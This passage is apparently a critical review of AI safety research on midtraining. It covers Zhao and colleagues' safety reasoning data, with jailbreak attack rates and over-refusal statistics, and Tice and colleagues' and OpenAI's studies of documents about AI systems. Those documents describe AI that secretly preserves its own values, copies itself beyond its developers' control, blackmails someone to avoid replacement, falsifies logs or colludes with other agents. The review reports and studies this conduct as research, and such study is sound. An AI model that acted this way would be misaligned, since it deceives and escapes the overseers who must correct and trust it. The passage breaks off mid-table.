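Adding a stage after pretraining takes far less computing than a new pretraining run. Zhao and colleagues added one to base models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families, the largest with 8 billion parameters. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, training took nine hours on four GPUs, after a few days of generating and checking data. They argue that safe answers and useful answers depend on the same skills: working out what the user wants, applying relevant knowledge, and considering the consequences of answering. They therefore train safety and general reasoning together, in one format.

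### Two prompts through the pipeline

The pipeline starts with about 185,000 prompts from public datasets. A little over half are general instructions, conversations and mathematics problems, and the rest come from safety datasets. Harmful prompts make up 23% of the total, so about half of the prompts from the safety datasets must be harmless. A quarter of the harmful prompts are disguised, for example as role-play, fiction or coded language. Each prompt comes with a safety label, notes on relevant facts, a draft analysis of consequences and a reference answer. Some also have a label for the jailbreak strategy, meaning the kind of disguise.

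The base model first uses this material to write a document with seven fixed fields. The table summarizes the documents for a harmless prompt and a harmful one.

| Field | "Recommend three practices for reducing food waste." | "How do I give someone bruises?" |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Recommend three household strategies | The user wants to injure someone and disguises the request |
| Core goal | Practical advice on planning, storage and leftovers | Information that makes it easier to hurt someone |
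| Relevant knowledge | Planned shopping prevents purchases that spoil | Bruising someone without consent is battery or assault |
| Key constraints | The advice must be practical and based on evidence | A fictional framing doesn't change the harm |
| Possible consequences | Lower grocery bills and less waste | A real person gets hurt |
| Best feasible path | Explain three specific practices | Decline, and offer help with stage makeup or a medical question |
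| Verification | Compare with advice from public agencies | Check that the answer gives no method and offers an alternative |

The same model then writes a reasoning trace and an answer, using the document and the reference answer. The trace has to cover intent, knowledge and consequences in continuous prose. For the food-waste prompt, the trace labels the request safe, names the three practices, mentions the benefits and rules out harmful use, and the answer explains the practices. For the other prompt, the trace identifies deliberate injury, cites the law on assault and ends with a decision to refuse, and the answer declines and suggests a counsellor or mediator.

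A larger model, Qwen3-32B, serves as judge and checks whether each trace uses the facts correctly, reasons coherently and reaches an answer consistent with the reference and the safety label. It also scores quality from 1 to 5. A trace must pass every check and score at least 4. Documents go through a similar filter. When everything written for a prompt fails, the base model tries again with the judge's comments, for up to three rounds. About 92% of the traces passed the checks, compared with 61% of the documents in the first round.

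The phrase "self-generated" overstates the base model's part. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 write documents for the same prompts. Its knowledge passages for these two match the base model's almost word for word, so both models evidently copied the supplied notes, whose origin the paper doesn't state. The filter's standards are also unclear, because the published document about bruises describes a fictional disguise that isn't in the prompt.

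Zhao and colleagues put the traces and answers into the chat template, with one of 20 wordings of a system prompt that asks for this kind of reasoning, and left the documents as plain text. They shuffled the two together, packed them into chunks of 3,072 tokens, and trained for one pass over about 200 million tokens, computing the loss on every token.

### Attack success before fine-tuning

They then tested each model on up to 300 prompts from each of seven safety test sets, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Utility is the average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and instruction following.

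| Model | ASR, base | ASR, midtrained | Utility, base | Utility, midtrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.4% | 8.4% | 29.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.1% | 6.6% | 47.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% | 4.9% | 70.3 | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 31.3% | 10.1% | 23.6 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.4% | 5.9% | 24.9 | 47.8 |

ASR fell sharply in both model families, but the base models were an easy baseline to beat because they had not yet learned to behave as assistants. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with fixed reference answers, the larger Llama model won 0% of comparisons before midtraining and 59% afterwards. The midtraining data contained complete conversations, including roughly 42,000 harmful prompts with refusals, so the stage also largely served as instruction tuning. Training on that many refusals would probably lower ASR whatever the stage was called.

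The share of harmful prompts made a large difference. Zhao and colleagues trained five versions of Qwen3-4B with different shares, keeping the total amount of data fixed. In this experiment, attack success rate (ASR) is the average over three test sets, and over-refusal is the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused.

| Harmful prompts in the data | ASR | Over-refusal | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
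| 0% | 46.6% | 1.1% | 80.2 |
| 25% | 8.5% | 9.7% | 81.6 |
| 50% | 9.0% | 19.4% | 79.9 |
| 75% | 4.7% | 34.9% | 79.8 |
| 100% | 0.0% | 88.0% | 45.0 |

With only harmful prompts, the model refused almost everything. A likely reason is that refusal training also links refusals to harmless wording that occurs in harmful requests (*Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, 2026). Harmless examples can correct this, but this version had none. The default share of 25% gave a good balance, although it still raised over-refusal from 1.1% to 9.7%. The paper reports over-refusal only for these five versions, all before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much over-refusal accompanied the low ASR of the fine-tuned models.

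The result in the first row also bears on the idea that safety comes from general reasoning. That model practised the same analysis of intent, knowledge and consequences, but only on harmless prompts, and its ASR was slightly higher than the base model's 42.3% on the same three sets. The shared format may help a model learn from harmful examples, but it didn't lower ASR without them.

Removing one part of the reasoning had less effect on safety than the paper's emphasis suggests. The attack success rate (ASR) on the seven main test sets was 6.6% with the full format, 8.7% without intent, 6.8% without knowledge and 9.6% without consequences. Most of the difference came from JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreak prompts people had used in practice, where ASR rose from 10.0% to between 20.4% and 30.4%, depending on which part was removed. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning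 Models* (2026) also found that short or template-based reasoning can be about as safe as long, complex reasoning.

Removing knowledge or consequences lowered utility by more than ten points. Most of the loss was on multiple-choice tests, which a program scores by looking for the chosen option, while arithmetic scores hardly changed. Some of the apparent loss of ability may therefore be a failure to state answers in the expected form.

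Adding the documents to midtraining nearly doubled the training time but had little effect on safety. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B had an average attack success rate of 5.5% with the reasoning records alone and 5.9% with the documents added. The differences at the other two model sizes were also below one percentage point. Almost all the benefit came from the reasoning records, which are conversations in a chat template and so resemble ordinary fine-tuning examples more than the documents do.

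### Fine-tuning with and without safety examples

Zhao and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on 10,000 examples, using three mixtures: only safety examples, only general examples, and equal numbers of both. The table gives ASR for Qwen3-4B. The averages for Sonnet-written midtraining data under the safety-only and general-only mixtures are calculated from the paper's results for each test set.

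| Training before fine-tuning | Safety only | Balanced | General only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, fine-tuned on Sonnet's traces | 26.8% | 22.8% | 29.1% |
| None, fine-tuned on its own traces | 9.9% | 10.8% | 13.6% |
| Safety Pretraining data | 4.8% | 7.7% | 17.3% |
| Alignment Pretraining data | 6.0% | 7.3% | 14.5% |
| Safety midtraining, written by Sonnet | 5.6% | 9.2% | 16.2% |
| Safety midtraining, written by the base model | 4.5% | 5.5% | 7.6% |

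The model midtrained on its own records had the lowest ASR under every mixture. General-only fine-tuning raised its ASR of 6.6% by only one point. The same fine-tuning raised ASR from 8.4% to 11.2% for the corresponding 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 4.9% to 5.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Utility remained high, at 74.9 for the 4-billion-parameter model.

Each model normally wrote its own fine-tuning traces, so the midtrained and ordinary models received different fine-tuning data. In a fairer comparison, where both were fine-tuned on Sonnet's traces, midtraining lowered ASR averaged over the three mixtures from 20.8% to 11.9% in the smallest model, from 26.2% to 9.4% in the middle one and from 12.6% to 6.7% in the largest. This is good evidence that adding the stage helps, but it doesn't show why, because the midtrained models also trained on far more safety data.

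The general-only test is easier to pass than its name suggests. Its examples contain no harmful requests, but their traces still include reasoning about the user's intent and the consequences of answering. One published output from a fine-tuned model, about a *Star Wars* quotation, begins with a note that the question raises "no safety concerns". The system prompt in both training and testing also describes the assistant as "helpful and safe" and includes an instruction to consider consequences. Reasoning about harmless prompts didn't make a model safe in the earlier experiment, but it could easily help an already safe model keep the habit of considering safety. Arithmetic problems without such reasoning would be a harder test.

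Fine-tuning on harmless examples also cut the ordinary 4-billion-parameter model's ASR from 34.1% to 13.6%. But the fine-tuned model won only 53.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, which measures general answer quality, against 83.0% for the midtrained model after the same kind of fine-tuning. A model that gives vague or repetitive answers will often fail to provide harmful help, which lowers its ASR without improving its judgement.

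Midtraining alone didn't make safety durable either. General-only fine-tuning raised ASR from 7.6% to 16.2% in the 4-billion-parameter model midtrained on Sonnet's records, and from 11.9% to 21.3% in the smallest model. Safety lasted much better when the base model had written the records, although differences in the fine-tuning traces may account for some of this. In a related result, *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that training a model on answers it samples as training proceeds gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than training it on another model's answers or on a fixed set of its own. So a mismatch between the training text and the way the model normally writes may make safety harder to keep.

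### Reinforcement learning on general tasks

The Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters also went through reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts, with Qwen3-32B scoring the answers. One run mixed safety prompts with general ones, while the other used only general prompts and gave no reward for safety.

Zhao and colleagues report that safety fell by 1.4 points in the midtrained 4-billion-parameter model and by 13.2 points in the base model. These figures compare each model's safety at the end of the mixed run with its safety at the end of the general-only run, and don't measure how safety changed during either. The base model had little safety training to lose, so its 13.2 points may largely measure how much it gained from safety rewards in the mixed run. The midtrained model finished the mixed run 5.9 points safer than the base model, which, combined with its smaller drop, puts it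 17.7 points ahead after general-only training. That lead is substantial, but it doesn't measure how much either model forgot.

Reinforcement learning may also be a mild test of whether safety behaviour survives further training. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* compared Qwen2.5 models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, and found that the rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points on average. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate by about 25 points, although in different, larger models. Those reinforcement learning experiments used rewards that a program could check, while Zhao and colleagues used scores from another model. Zhao and colleagues also used a learning rate only a twentieth of the one in their fine-tuning. A model could plausibly keep its refusals through such training even if it had learned them in an ordinary way.

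### The same data used for midtraining and for fine-tuning

The paper's main evidence that the stage itself matters is another experiment on Qwen3-4B, which uses about 182,000 reasoning records, without the documents, for either fine-tuning or midtraining.

| Training | ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 22.8% | 68.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the midtraining records | 22.8% | 68.9 |
| Midtraining on the same records | 7.5% | 74.7 |
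| The same midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5.4% | 74.6 |

Zhao and colleagues found that the same records lowered the attack success rate only in midtraining, and they conclude that the stage matters. The comparison is much weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears.

The standard model in the first row has the same scores on every test set as the model fine-tuned on Sonnet's traces, so they are the same model. Fine-tuning on the base model's own traces had already reached 10.8%. The Sonnet result at this size is also suspicious. Training on safety examples alone left ASR at 26.8%, compared with 8.0% for the smaller model and 7.0% for the larger one. On ARC-Challenge, a test of science questions, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 63.3% after balanced fine-tuning, well below the smaller model's 78.7%. Something probably went wrong in this run, so matching its ASR is weak evidence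 about the midtraining records.

The second row is stranger, because fine-tuning on 182,000 records, including roughly 42,000 harmful prompts with refusals, produced twice the ASR of fine-tuning on 10,000 self-written examples. That ASR was also higher than the 13.6% reached with no harmful prompts. On JailbreakHub, this model complied with 44.8% of the prompts, the same rate as the base model. Either the training procedure used the records very poorly or something went wrong in this run.

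The usual procedures for fine-tuning and midtraining also differ in loss, passes and packing, so the number of updates differs greatly. Both use batches of 64 sequences and the same peak learning rate, $2 \times 10^{-5}$. If the direct fine-tuning followed the usual procedure, with three passes over unpacked records, it made about

$$\frac{182{,}000 \times 3}{64} \approx 8{,}500$$

updates to the parameters, against roughly 540 in midtraining. The paper gives no separate settings for this run. So many extra updates could have caused overfitting.

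Even a perfectly matched comparison wouldn't test whether safety training should come earlier. Both runs start from the same base model, and the 7.5% result comes before any further training, so the records come at the same point in training whether the run is called midtraining or fine-tuning. If the gap between 22.8% and 7.5% is real, it must come from the training procedure. A likely cause is the loss on the user's words. If so, a developer might get the same benefit during fine-tuning by changing the loss.

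One way to find out would be to repeat the fine-tuning run with one pass over the data and the loss computed on every token. The reasoning-only midtraining took less than five hours on this model, so the missing runs would take little time compared with the rest of the project.

### How unfamiliar the attacks were

Zhao and colleagues say the training and test prompts don't overlap. Their main averages also leave out two mathematics tests and the two safety benchmarks that share a source with the training data, WildJailbreak and BeaverTails.

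The remaining attacks are still familiar despite these precautions. The midtraining data included role-play, fiction and coded language because safety test sets use these disguises. When the base model wrote each document, its input also included a label naming the prompt's disguise and an instruction to identify the underlying request. Four of the seven main test sets consist of direct harmful requests. The results mostly concern generalization to new examples of familiar kinds of request, which is useful but easier than resisting a new style of request.

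JailbreakHub is the most informative of the seven because it contains real disguised attacks and wasn't a source of training prompts. After balanced fine-tuning, the attack success rate on it was 25.1% for the ordinary 4-billion-parameter model and 3.0% for the midtrained one. After general-only fine-tuning, the rates were 22.4% and 8.7%. The midtrained model's improvement is large in both cases, though it may partly come from training on similar role-play and fictional prompts.

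In one published example of the midtrained model's better judgement, a user claims to have a rare psychological condition and asks for a history paper that plays down foreign intervention in the Syrian civil war. The ordinary fine-tuned model flags the risk of misleading readers, but then reasons that the user wants to play down the facts, not deny them, and writes the paper. The midtrained model identifies the request as disinformation, declines and offers a balanced account. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes the ordinary model's failure in other reasoning models, which reasoned their way around their own safety training. A single pair of answers can't show that midtraining prevents this in general.

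The tests used prompts fixed in advance. No test tuned a suffix to a particular midtrained model or wrote a harmful opening into its answers, although both kinds of attack had broken models that refused plain requests. The low rates here apply to a user who tries an existing jailbreak, and could greatly understate the risk from someone who adapts the attack after each failure.

A 512-token limit on each answer, including its reasoning trace, may also have lowered the measured rates. The instructions for writing traces suggested 150 to 400 words, so a long trace could use up most of the limit before any harmful instructions appeared. Because ordinary and midtrained models may reason at different lengths, the limit could also affect the gap between their measured rates.

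### Fairness to the other early interventions

The models trained on Safety Pretraining and Alignment Pretraining data had the advantage of more data, about 2.7 billion and 1.3 billion tokens respectively, compared with 200 million in safety midtraining. After balanced fine-tuning, their attack success rates on Qwen3-4B were only about two points higher than the safety-midtrained model's. After general-only fine-tuning, they were ten and seven points higher, respectively.

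But the models weren't fine-tuned in the same way. Those trained on the older datasets learned from traces written by a safety-midtrained model of the same size, while the safety-midtrained model learned from its own traces. Learning from another model's traces may have helped the older-dataset models by passing on some of its safety reasoning, or hurt them because the traces didn't match how they normally write. These models were also fine-tuned in batches of 16 examples instead of the standard 64, so they received about 1,700 updates instead of 420. The extra updates on harmless data could have weakened their refusals further.

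The datasets also had different purposes. Alignment Pretraining was mainly about how AI systems themselves behave, so a test of responses to harmful user requests covers little of what it was meant to change. Maini and colleagues designed the Safety Pretraining data for training from scratch, alongside special tags that can steer a model's answers. Adding the text to a finished Qwen3 model tests whether the data is useful late in training, but doesn't reproduce their method.

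The same text can be more useful late in training if it is used differently. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model respond to prompts from the Safety Pretraining data, and trained it towards SafeLM's probabilities at each token. They then applied the usual safety fine-tuning and trained the model on GSM8K arithmetic. The arithmetic training raised its average ASR by 5.00 points, compared with 11.58 points for a model that had received only the usual safety fine-tuning. An ordinary pretrained model can therefore acquire some of SafeLM's durability late in training, although this method needs a safety-pretrained model as the teacher.

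## Midtraining on documents about how AI systems behave

Zhao and colleagues' midtraining records teach a model how to respond when a user asks for something harmful, whereas alignment documents are about the model's own behaviour. For example, an AI system might find a way to copy itself to a server outside its developers' control and have to decide whether to use it or report it. Ordinary safety data contains few such cases, while the web contains many stories and essays about machines that deceive people or resist shutdown.

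### Self-fulfilling misalignment

Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that training models on text about misbehaving AI systems makes them misbehave. During pretraining, a model learns to predict what many kinds of people and characters do, and a developer later tells it that it is an AI assistant. If the AI systems in its training text usually schemed against their makers, scheming becomes a likely continuation of the assistant's role. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out the idea in a 2025 essay. He describes it as still "pretty hypothetical" in the Transformer article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

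Tice and colleagues define a base model's alignment prior as the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour it produces when a prompt gives it a particular persona. One model can therefore have different priors for an AI assistant and a ship's captain. The team estimates the prior for an assistant by telling the model that it is an AI and giving it their two-option scenarios.

There is some evidence that character traits form early and outlast later training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions in Olmo 3's internal state that correspond to such traits, and these were present within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Post-training changed how the traits were expressed but didn't erase the directions. This makes a lasting alignment prior plausible, though it doesn't show that text about AI creates one.

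Stories about people can also shape an assistant's behaviour. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people, including 100 in which a helpful adviser began giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The resulting assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. In other experiments, assistants picked up habits more readily from helpful characters than from dismissive ones. If a character's resemblance to the assistant matters more than whether it is labelled an AI, a filter that removes stories about robots will miss some of the text that shapes the assistant.

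Even if the hypothesis is right, it covers only misconduct a model learns by imitation. A commenter on the December 2025 version of the study by Tice and colleagues objected that a capable agent with almost any goal has reason to seek power, whatever it has read. Experiments in which small models choose between two written options can't settle that dispute.

### Documents about the test scenarios

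To test the hypothesis, Tice and colleagues had language models write documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. For each test question based on articles and podcasts about AI safety, the models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI makes the aligned choice and about as many in which it makes the misaligned one. The documents take forms such as research papers, news reports and film summaries, and explain why the AI rejected the alternative.

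In one aligned example, a textbook chapter describes an AI that has to design its own successor. The AI gives the successor the developers' official goals, and the chapter discusses why preserving the AI's own values would have been less sound. In the matching misaligned chapter, the AI secretly preserves its own values while appearing to comply. The researchers estimate that generating 11 billion tokens of such text cost $4,000 to $8,000, compared with about $35,000 to train each model.

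The documents made up about 1% of the tokens in pretraining and midtraining. The researchers trained another model on data from which they had removed most mentions of AI. The table shows how often the 6.9-billion-parameter base models made misaligned choices.

| Training data | Questions that seeded the documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
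| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the held-out questions. The evidence that ordinary web text does harm is weaker. The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining text, and technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" triggered it most often. It also discarded neutral and thoughtful writing about AI, such as a news report on a public discussion of military AI ethics, so we can't attribute the filtered model's lower rate solely to the removal of text that portrays AI as a villain. Adding misaligned documents throughout training raised the rate by only six points on the seed questions and had no effect on the held-out ones.

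In two experiments, midtraining on fiction worked much less well on the test questions than midtraining on documents about specific scenarios. The first added 5,219 public-domain stories (about 880 million tokens) rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The second used 28,872 stories about a virtuous character with an invented name, based on a list of principles.

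Tice and colleagues suggest that most of the text in fiction is plot and scenery. In the discussion of the December version, one of them guessed that the stories contained perhaps a twentieth as many direct descriptions of how the character should behave as the scenario documents did. A commenter suspected that the scenario documents worked largely because they closely resembled the test questions. Both explanations fit the results, because the scenario documents contain more of these descriptions and also resemble the test questions more than the stories do. *Story Imprinting* shows that stories can change an assistant's behaviour, but its stories repeated one narrow habit many times, which is far easier to learn than general good character.

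### Throughout training, in midtraining or at the end

To compare stages, Tice and colleagues trained more models that received the documents only in midtraining, or only in a final stage after midtraining. The final stage had 1 billion tokens, half from synthetic documents and half from replayed midtraining data. All the models then went through the same instruction tuning and preference optimization. The table shows the models' misaligned choices on the seed questions. For the last column, each model was given a system prompt describing it as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

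| Documents | Base model | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, helpful-honest-harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Aligned, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Aligned, final stage only | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
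| Misaligned, final stage only | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

Before post-training, documents introduced later in training had a stronger effect in both directions, but post-training removed much of that advantage. Afterward, aligned documents were about equally effective whether the model trained on them throughout or only in the final stage, even though the final stage used less than a tenth as many document tokens. Using them only in midtraining was less effective than either. The order was the same on the held-out questions, with rates of 9.6% for documents throughout, 12.6% for the final stage and 21.6% for midtraining.

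Tice and colleagues conclude that midtraining provides most of the benefit, but after post-training the share depends on the prompt. Midtraining alone produced 81% of the full improvement with the helpful-honest-harmless prompt and 49% without a system prompt.

Training on about 500 million tokens of documents worked better in the final stage than in midtraining. However, the documents made up half of the text in the final stage and 1% in midtraining. Each update used about 4.2 million tokens, so the model trained on about 42,000 document tokens in each of 12,000 midtraining updates, compared with 2.1 million in each of about 240 final-stage updates. The better result may come from this higher concentration rather than from the stage at which the documents were added. Extra training alone can't explain the effect, because the two final-stage models received the same amount and still scored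 30 points apart without a system prompt.

Based on these results, the researchers' organisation is moving away from full pretraining runs. *Announcing Geodesic Research* explains that midtraining "can do the job" and lets the organisation work with larger open models.

Minder and colleagues found that comments added only in midtraining gave no benefit on unfamiliar dilemmas, which is a reason for caution. In one of those dilemmas, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must choose between reporting them and keeping the drug available. The comments were reflections on ordinary web text and did not target such dilemmas, whereas the documents used by Tice and colleagues describe AI systems making choices very similar to those in their test. Late training may be enough to teach a model what an AI does in a familiar kind of scenario, but teaching it to apply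 general values to new kinds may take longer. Training one model on both kinds of text at both stages would test this.

### Capability cost and later fine-tuning

Average performance on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45% for the model with aligned documents throughout training, and to 47% for both late versions. Tice and colleagues call this loss minimal, but scores on some tests fell further. With documents throughout, accuracy fell from 85% to 74% on an easy science test and from 66% to 55% on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense where guessing gives 50%. The late versions lost six points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Some of these differences may be variation between runs. The model given misaligned documents throughout lost 12 points on PIQA, while the model given them only in the final stage had the same overall average as the ordinary model.

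To test whether the effect would survive later training, the researchers fine-tuned the post-trained models on about 729 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. All the models roughly kept their earlier misalignment rates. The benefit of the aligned documents therefore lasted, but so did the ordinary model's higher rate, so the documents hadn't made their model especially resistant to change. The test was also fairly mild, because much of the new data shared the format of the evaluation.

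In the December version, Tice and colleagues reported the opposite pattern. After about 120 million tokens of similar fine-tuning, the ordinary model and the one given misaligned documents returned to their base-model rates, while the model given aligned documents improved further. The researchers took this as evidence of elasticity, a supposed pull back towards pretraining behaviour. The pull disappeared in a new set of models fine-tuned on six times as much data. The later result deserves more weight because it covers a longer fine-tuning run, but nobody has explained the change.

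Aligned documents also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that appears after training on narrowly harmful examples. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless extreme-sports advice. All four became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining mixture consistently did better than the others. After the financial training, the model given aligned documents answered a question about ruling the world by recommending "absolute censorship". *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure. Documents taught a model the intended belief about cheating on its training tasks but did not prevent the wider misalignment that followed.

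### OpenAI's test with a reasoning model

These models were small by current standards, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), Tomek Korbak and colleagues tried the same documents on a stronger pretrained model, about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 aligned documents, about 340 million tokens, with no other text mixed in. They trained a second on the same number of misaligned documents, and a third skipped midtraining.

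All three models then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and question answering. The researchers left out safety training because it could have strengthened or masked the effect of the documents. After training, the models scored similarly on science and programming tests, so differences in general ability shouldn't distort the comparison.

On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the model trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as the hypothesis predicts. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the held-out questions. All three models also chose the aligned action much more often than the models in that study had.

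The researchers next ran seven chat evaluations. One reused real ChatGPT conversations that tended to draw out deception and had the model write the next reply. Another gave the model a strong incentive to blackmail someone to avoid replacement. On five of the seven, training on aligned and misaligned documents produced similar scores. Aligned documents led to better results on blackmail, while misaligned ones led to better results on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs involving human well-being. On all seven, training on either kind of document produced results at least as good as training on neither.

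Agentic evaluations tested whether the models would secretly break rules or cheat on impossible programming tasks. The model given aligned documents did best on the tests for collusion between agents and falsifying logs, but worst on the test that involved verifying a long document. Averaged over these evaluations, the three models didn't differ significantly.

### Why the two studies differ

The studies found effects in the same direction but of different sizes on the one test they share. The OpenAI study also tested chat and agentic behaviour, which the smaller models were not tested on.

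A stronger model has less room to improve on the shared questions. OLMo 2 7B, an ordinary open model about the same size as Tice and colleagues' models but much more capable, chose the misaligned action 7.7% of the time with the helpful-honest-harmless prompt. Models trained on billions of tokens of aligned documents did about as well, at 9.3% with ordinary web text and 7.3% with other text about AI filtered out. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time with a similar prompt, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A capable model can evidently identify the answer its developers want, so training on aligned documents can do little to improve its results on these questions.

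OpenAI found that scores on every chat evaluation except blackmail were still rising during reinforcement learning, so that ceiling doesn't explain the chat results. Large model size by itself doesn't seem to make midtraining ineffective either. Baines and colleagues used documents to steer a model with about 110 billion parameters in their invented trading world, while the documents had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model at any dose they tried.

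Post-training is a more likely cause. The smaller models received safety examples in both instruction tuning and preference optimization, while OpenAI's received none but went through reinforcement learning. In the trading experiments, replacing supervised practice with reinforcement learning without written reasoning cut the documents' advantage from 34 points to 8. The lack of safety examples may matter too, since Minder and colleagues found that early comments helped on dilemmas only when later training matched them. Still, OpenAI's post-training can't have erased the documents' influence completely, because the results on the multiple-choice questions still followed the expected order.

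The format of the questions may have exaggerated the original effect. The smaller models had been trained on a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions and hadn't learned to reason before answering. Such a model may choose the option that resembles its training documents. OpenAI's models reasoned first, so they could compare the two actions and identify what was wrong with one of them.

How closely a test resembles the training documents best explains the differences in results. The three models in the OpenAI study differed clearly on the seed questions, less on the held-out questions, and not consistently in chat or agentic tasks. Their size and post-training did not change between tests, so neither can account for this decline. Results from the smaller models also support this explanation. Aligned documents lowered two antisocial personality scores in the base models, but post-training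 removed most of the effect, and scores on traits such as openness and extraversion hardly changed at any point.

OpenAI's comparison doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliar subject matter from the effect of a new format, because the chat and agentic tests changed both. Rewriting the original scenarios as open-ended conversations and as tasks with real tools would change only the format. If the documents still helped, the effect wouldn't depend on the two-option format, and the problem in the chat and agentic tests would be unfamiliar subject matter.

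The quantity of documents could also matter, and OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that 340 million tokens may have been too few. In Tice and colleagues' final-stage result, 500 million tokens were nearly as effective as 5.5 billion, which makes this explanation less likely. But their model was smaller, and the documents had far less pretraining to counteract.

### When misaligned documents help

It is harder to explain why misaligned documents sometimes improved behaviour. OpenAI's researchers suggest that both kinds of document make alignment failures more salient to the model, so that it learns good conduct from fewer examples during reinforcement learning. A story about an AI that falsifies a log still shows the model in detail what falsifying a log involves. This explanation parallels the earlier finding that some toxic pretraining text helped models represent toxicity more distinctly.

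The smaller models show something similar. Without a system prompt, the model given misaligned documents throughout training made misaligned choices 26.9% of the time after post-training, compared with 34.9% for the model given no documents. A simple calculation separates the benefit that both kinds of document share from the effect of what they recommend. Let $b$ be the misalignment rate without documents, $a$ the rate with aligned ones and $m$ the rate with misaligned ones:

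$$\text{shared benefit} = b - \frac{a+m}{2}, \qquad \text{effect of direction} = \frac{m-a}{2}$$

| When the model trained on the documents | Shared benefit | Effect of direction |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 14.9 points | 6.9 points |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 points | 10.2 points |
| Final stage only | 4.5 points | 15.3 points |

The two columns add up to the improvement from aligned documents. With documents throughout training, the shared benefit makes up about two-thirds of that improvement, and even the misaligned documents lowered the rate by 8 points. This fits the salience explanation better than the copying explanation, in which models simply copy the AI systems they read about. With documents added late, whether they were aligned or misaligned mattered much more, as the copying explanation predicts.

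The evidence for the large shared benefit comes from a single training run. That model's misalignment rate fell sharply during the first 2,000 updates of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents in its data hadn't changed. Tice and colleagues couldn't explain the fall. Repeating the run would show whether the benefit is real.

Testing salience properly requires two more comparison models. In the OpenAI experiment, the model without documents also trained on 340 million fewer tokens, so one new model should train on that much ordinary text. The other should train on documents that describe the same dilemmas in equal detail but stop before the AI decides. If salience causes the effect, these undecided documents should help about as much as the aligned and misaligned ones, and all three should help more than ordinary text. If models copy the behaviour they read about, the undecided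 documents should help less than the aligned ones and more than the misaligned ones.

If salience is the explanation, the models should also start reinforcement learning with similar behaviour and then diverge, as those given the documents learn faster. A harsher test would reward the models for cheating. If the documents make misconduct easier to represent, they might also speed up learning to cheat, which could leave a developer with flawed rewards worse off.

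The documents might instead teach models to recognise when someone is testing them, a possibility OpenAI's researchers raise. Both chat evaluations with substantial gains used artificial scenarios, while the one built from real conversations showed no substantial gain. This is weak evidence, because several other artificial evaluations also showed no substantial gain. Researchers could check by counting how often each model's reasoning mentions being tested, and by giving each model the same choice once in an obvious evaluation and once in what looks like ordinary work.

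## Teaching rules and reasons before demonstrations

Alignment documents could also work less directly, by changing what a model learns from its later training. Safety fine-tuning relies mostly on demonstrations, which show the model what to do but not why. A model trained to refuse to sabotage a rival system might learn that sabotage is wrong, or only that it should avoid whatever its developers seem to be checking for. Both lessons fit every example and lead to different behaviour only in situations the examples don't cover. If the model has already read that AI systems like itself refuse sabotage because it is dishonest, the same examples may reinforce that reason rather than the habit of avoiding what developers check for.

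### One demonstration, two rules

Baines and colleagues made this idea testable by inventing a trading world where an AI dispatcher assigns crews to voyages and a script can work out which crew the dispatcher would choose under each motive. Under the charter, a crew qualifies for a voyage if its skill at least matches the voyage's difficulty, it has made fewer than three voyages this week, and it has any specialty the voyage requires. The voyage goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages this year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest, then the one with the most deferrals this quarter, then the one with the lowest registry rank. The charter has no rule about money. Under the competing rule, called Coin, the dispatcher picks the cheapest crew.

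In one demonstration, a run of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days and a specialty in tide timing. All five crews have that specialty.

| Crew | Skill | Fixed fee + daily rate × 15 sailor-days + specialty fee | Total quote |
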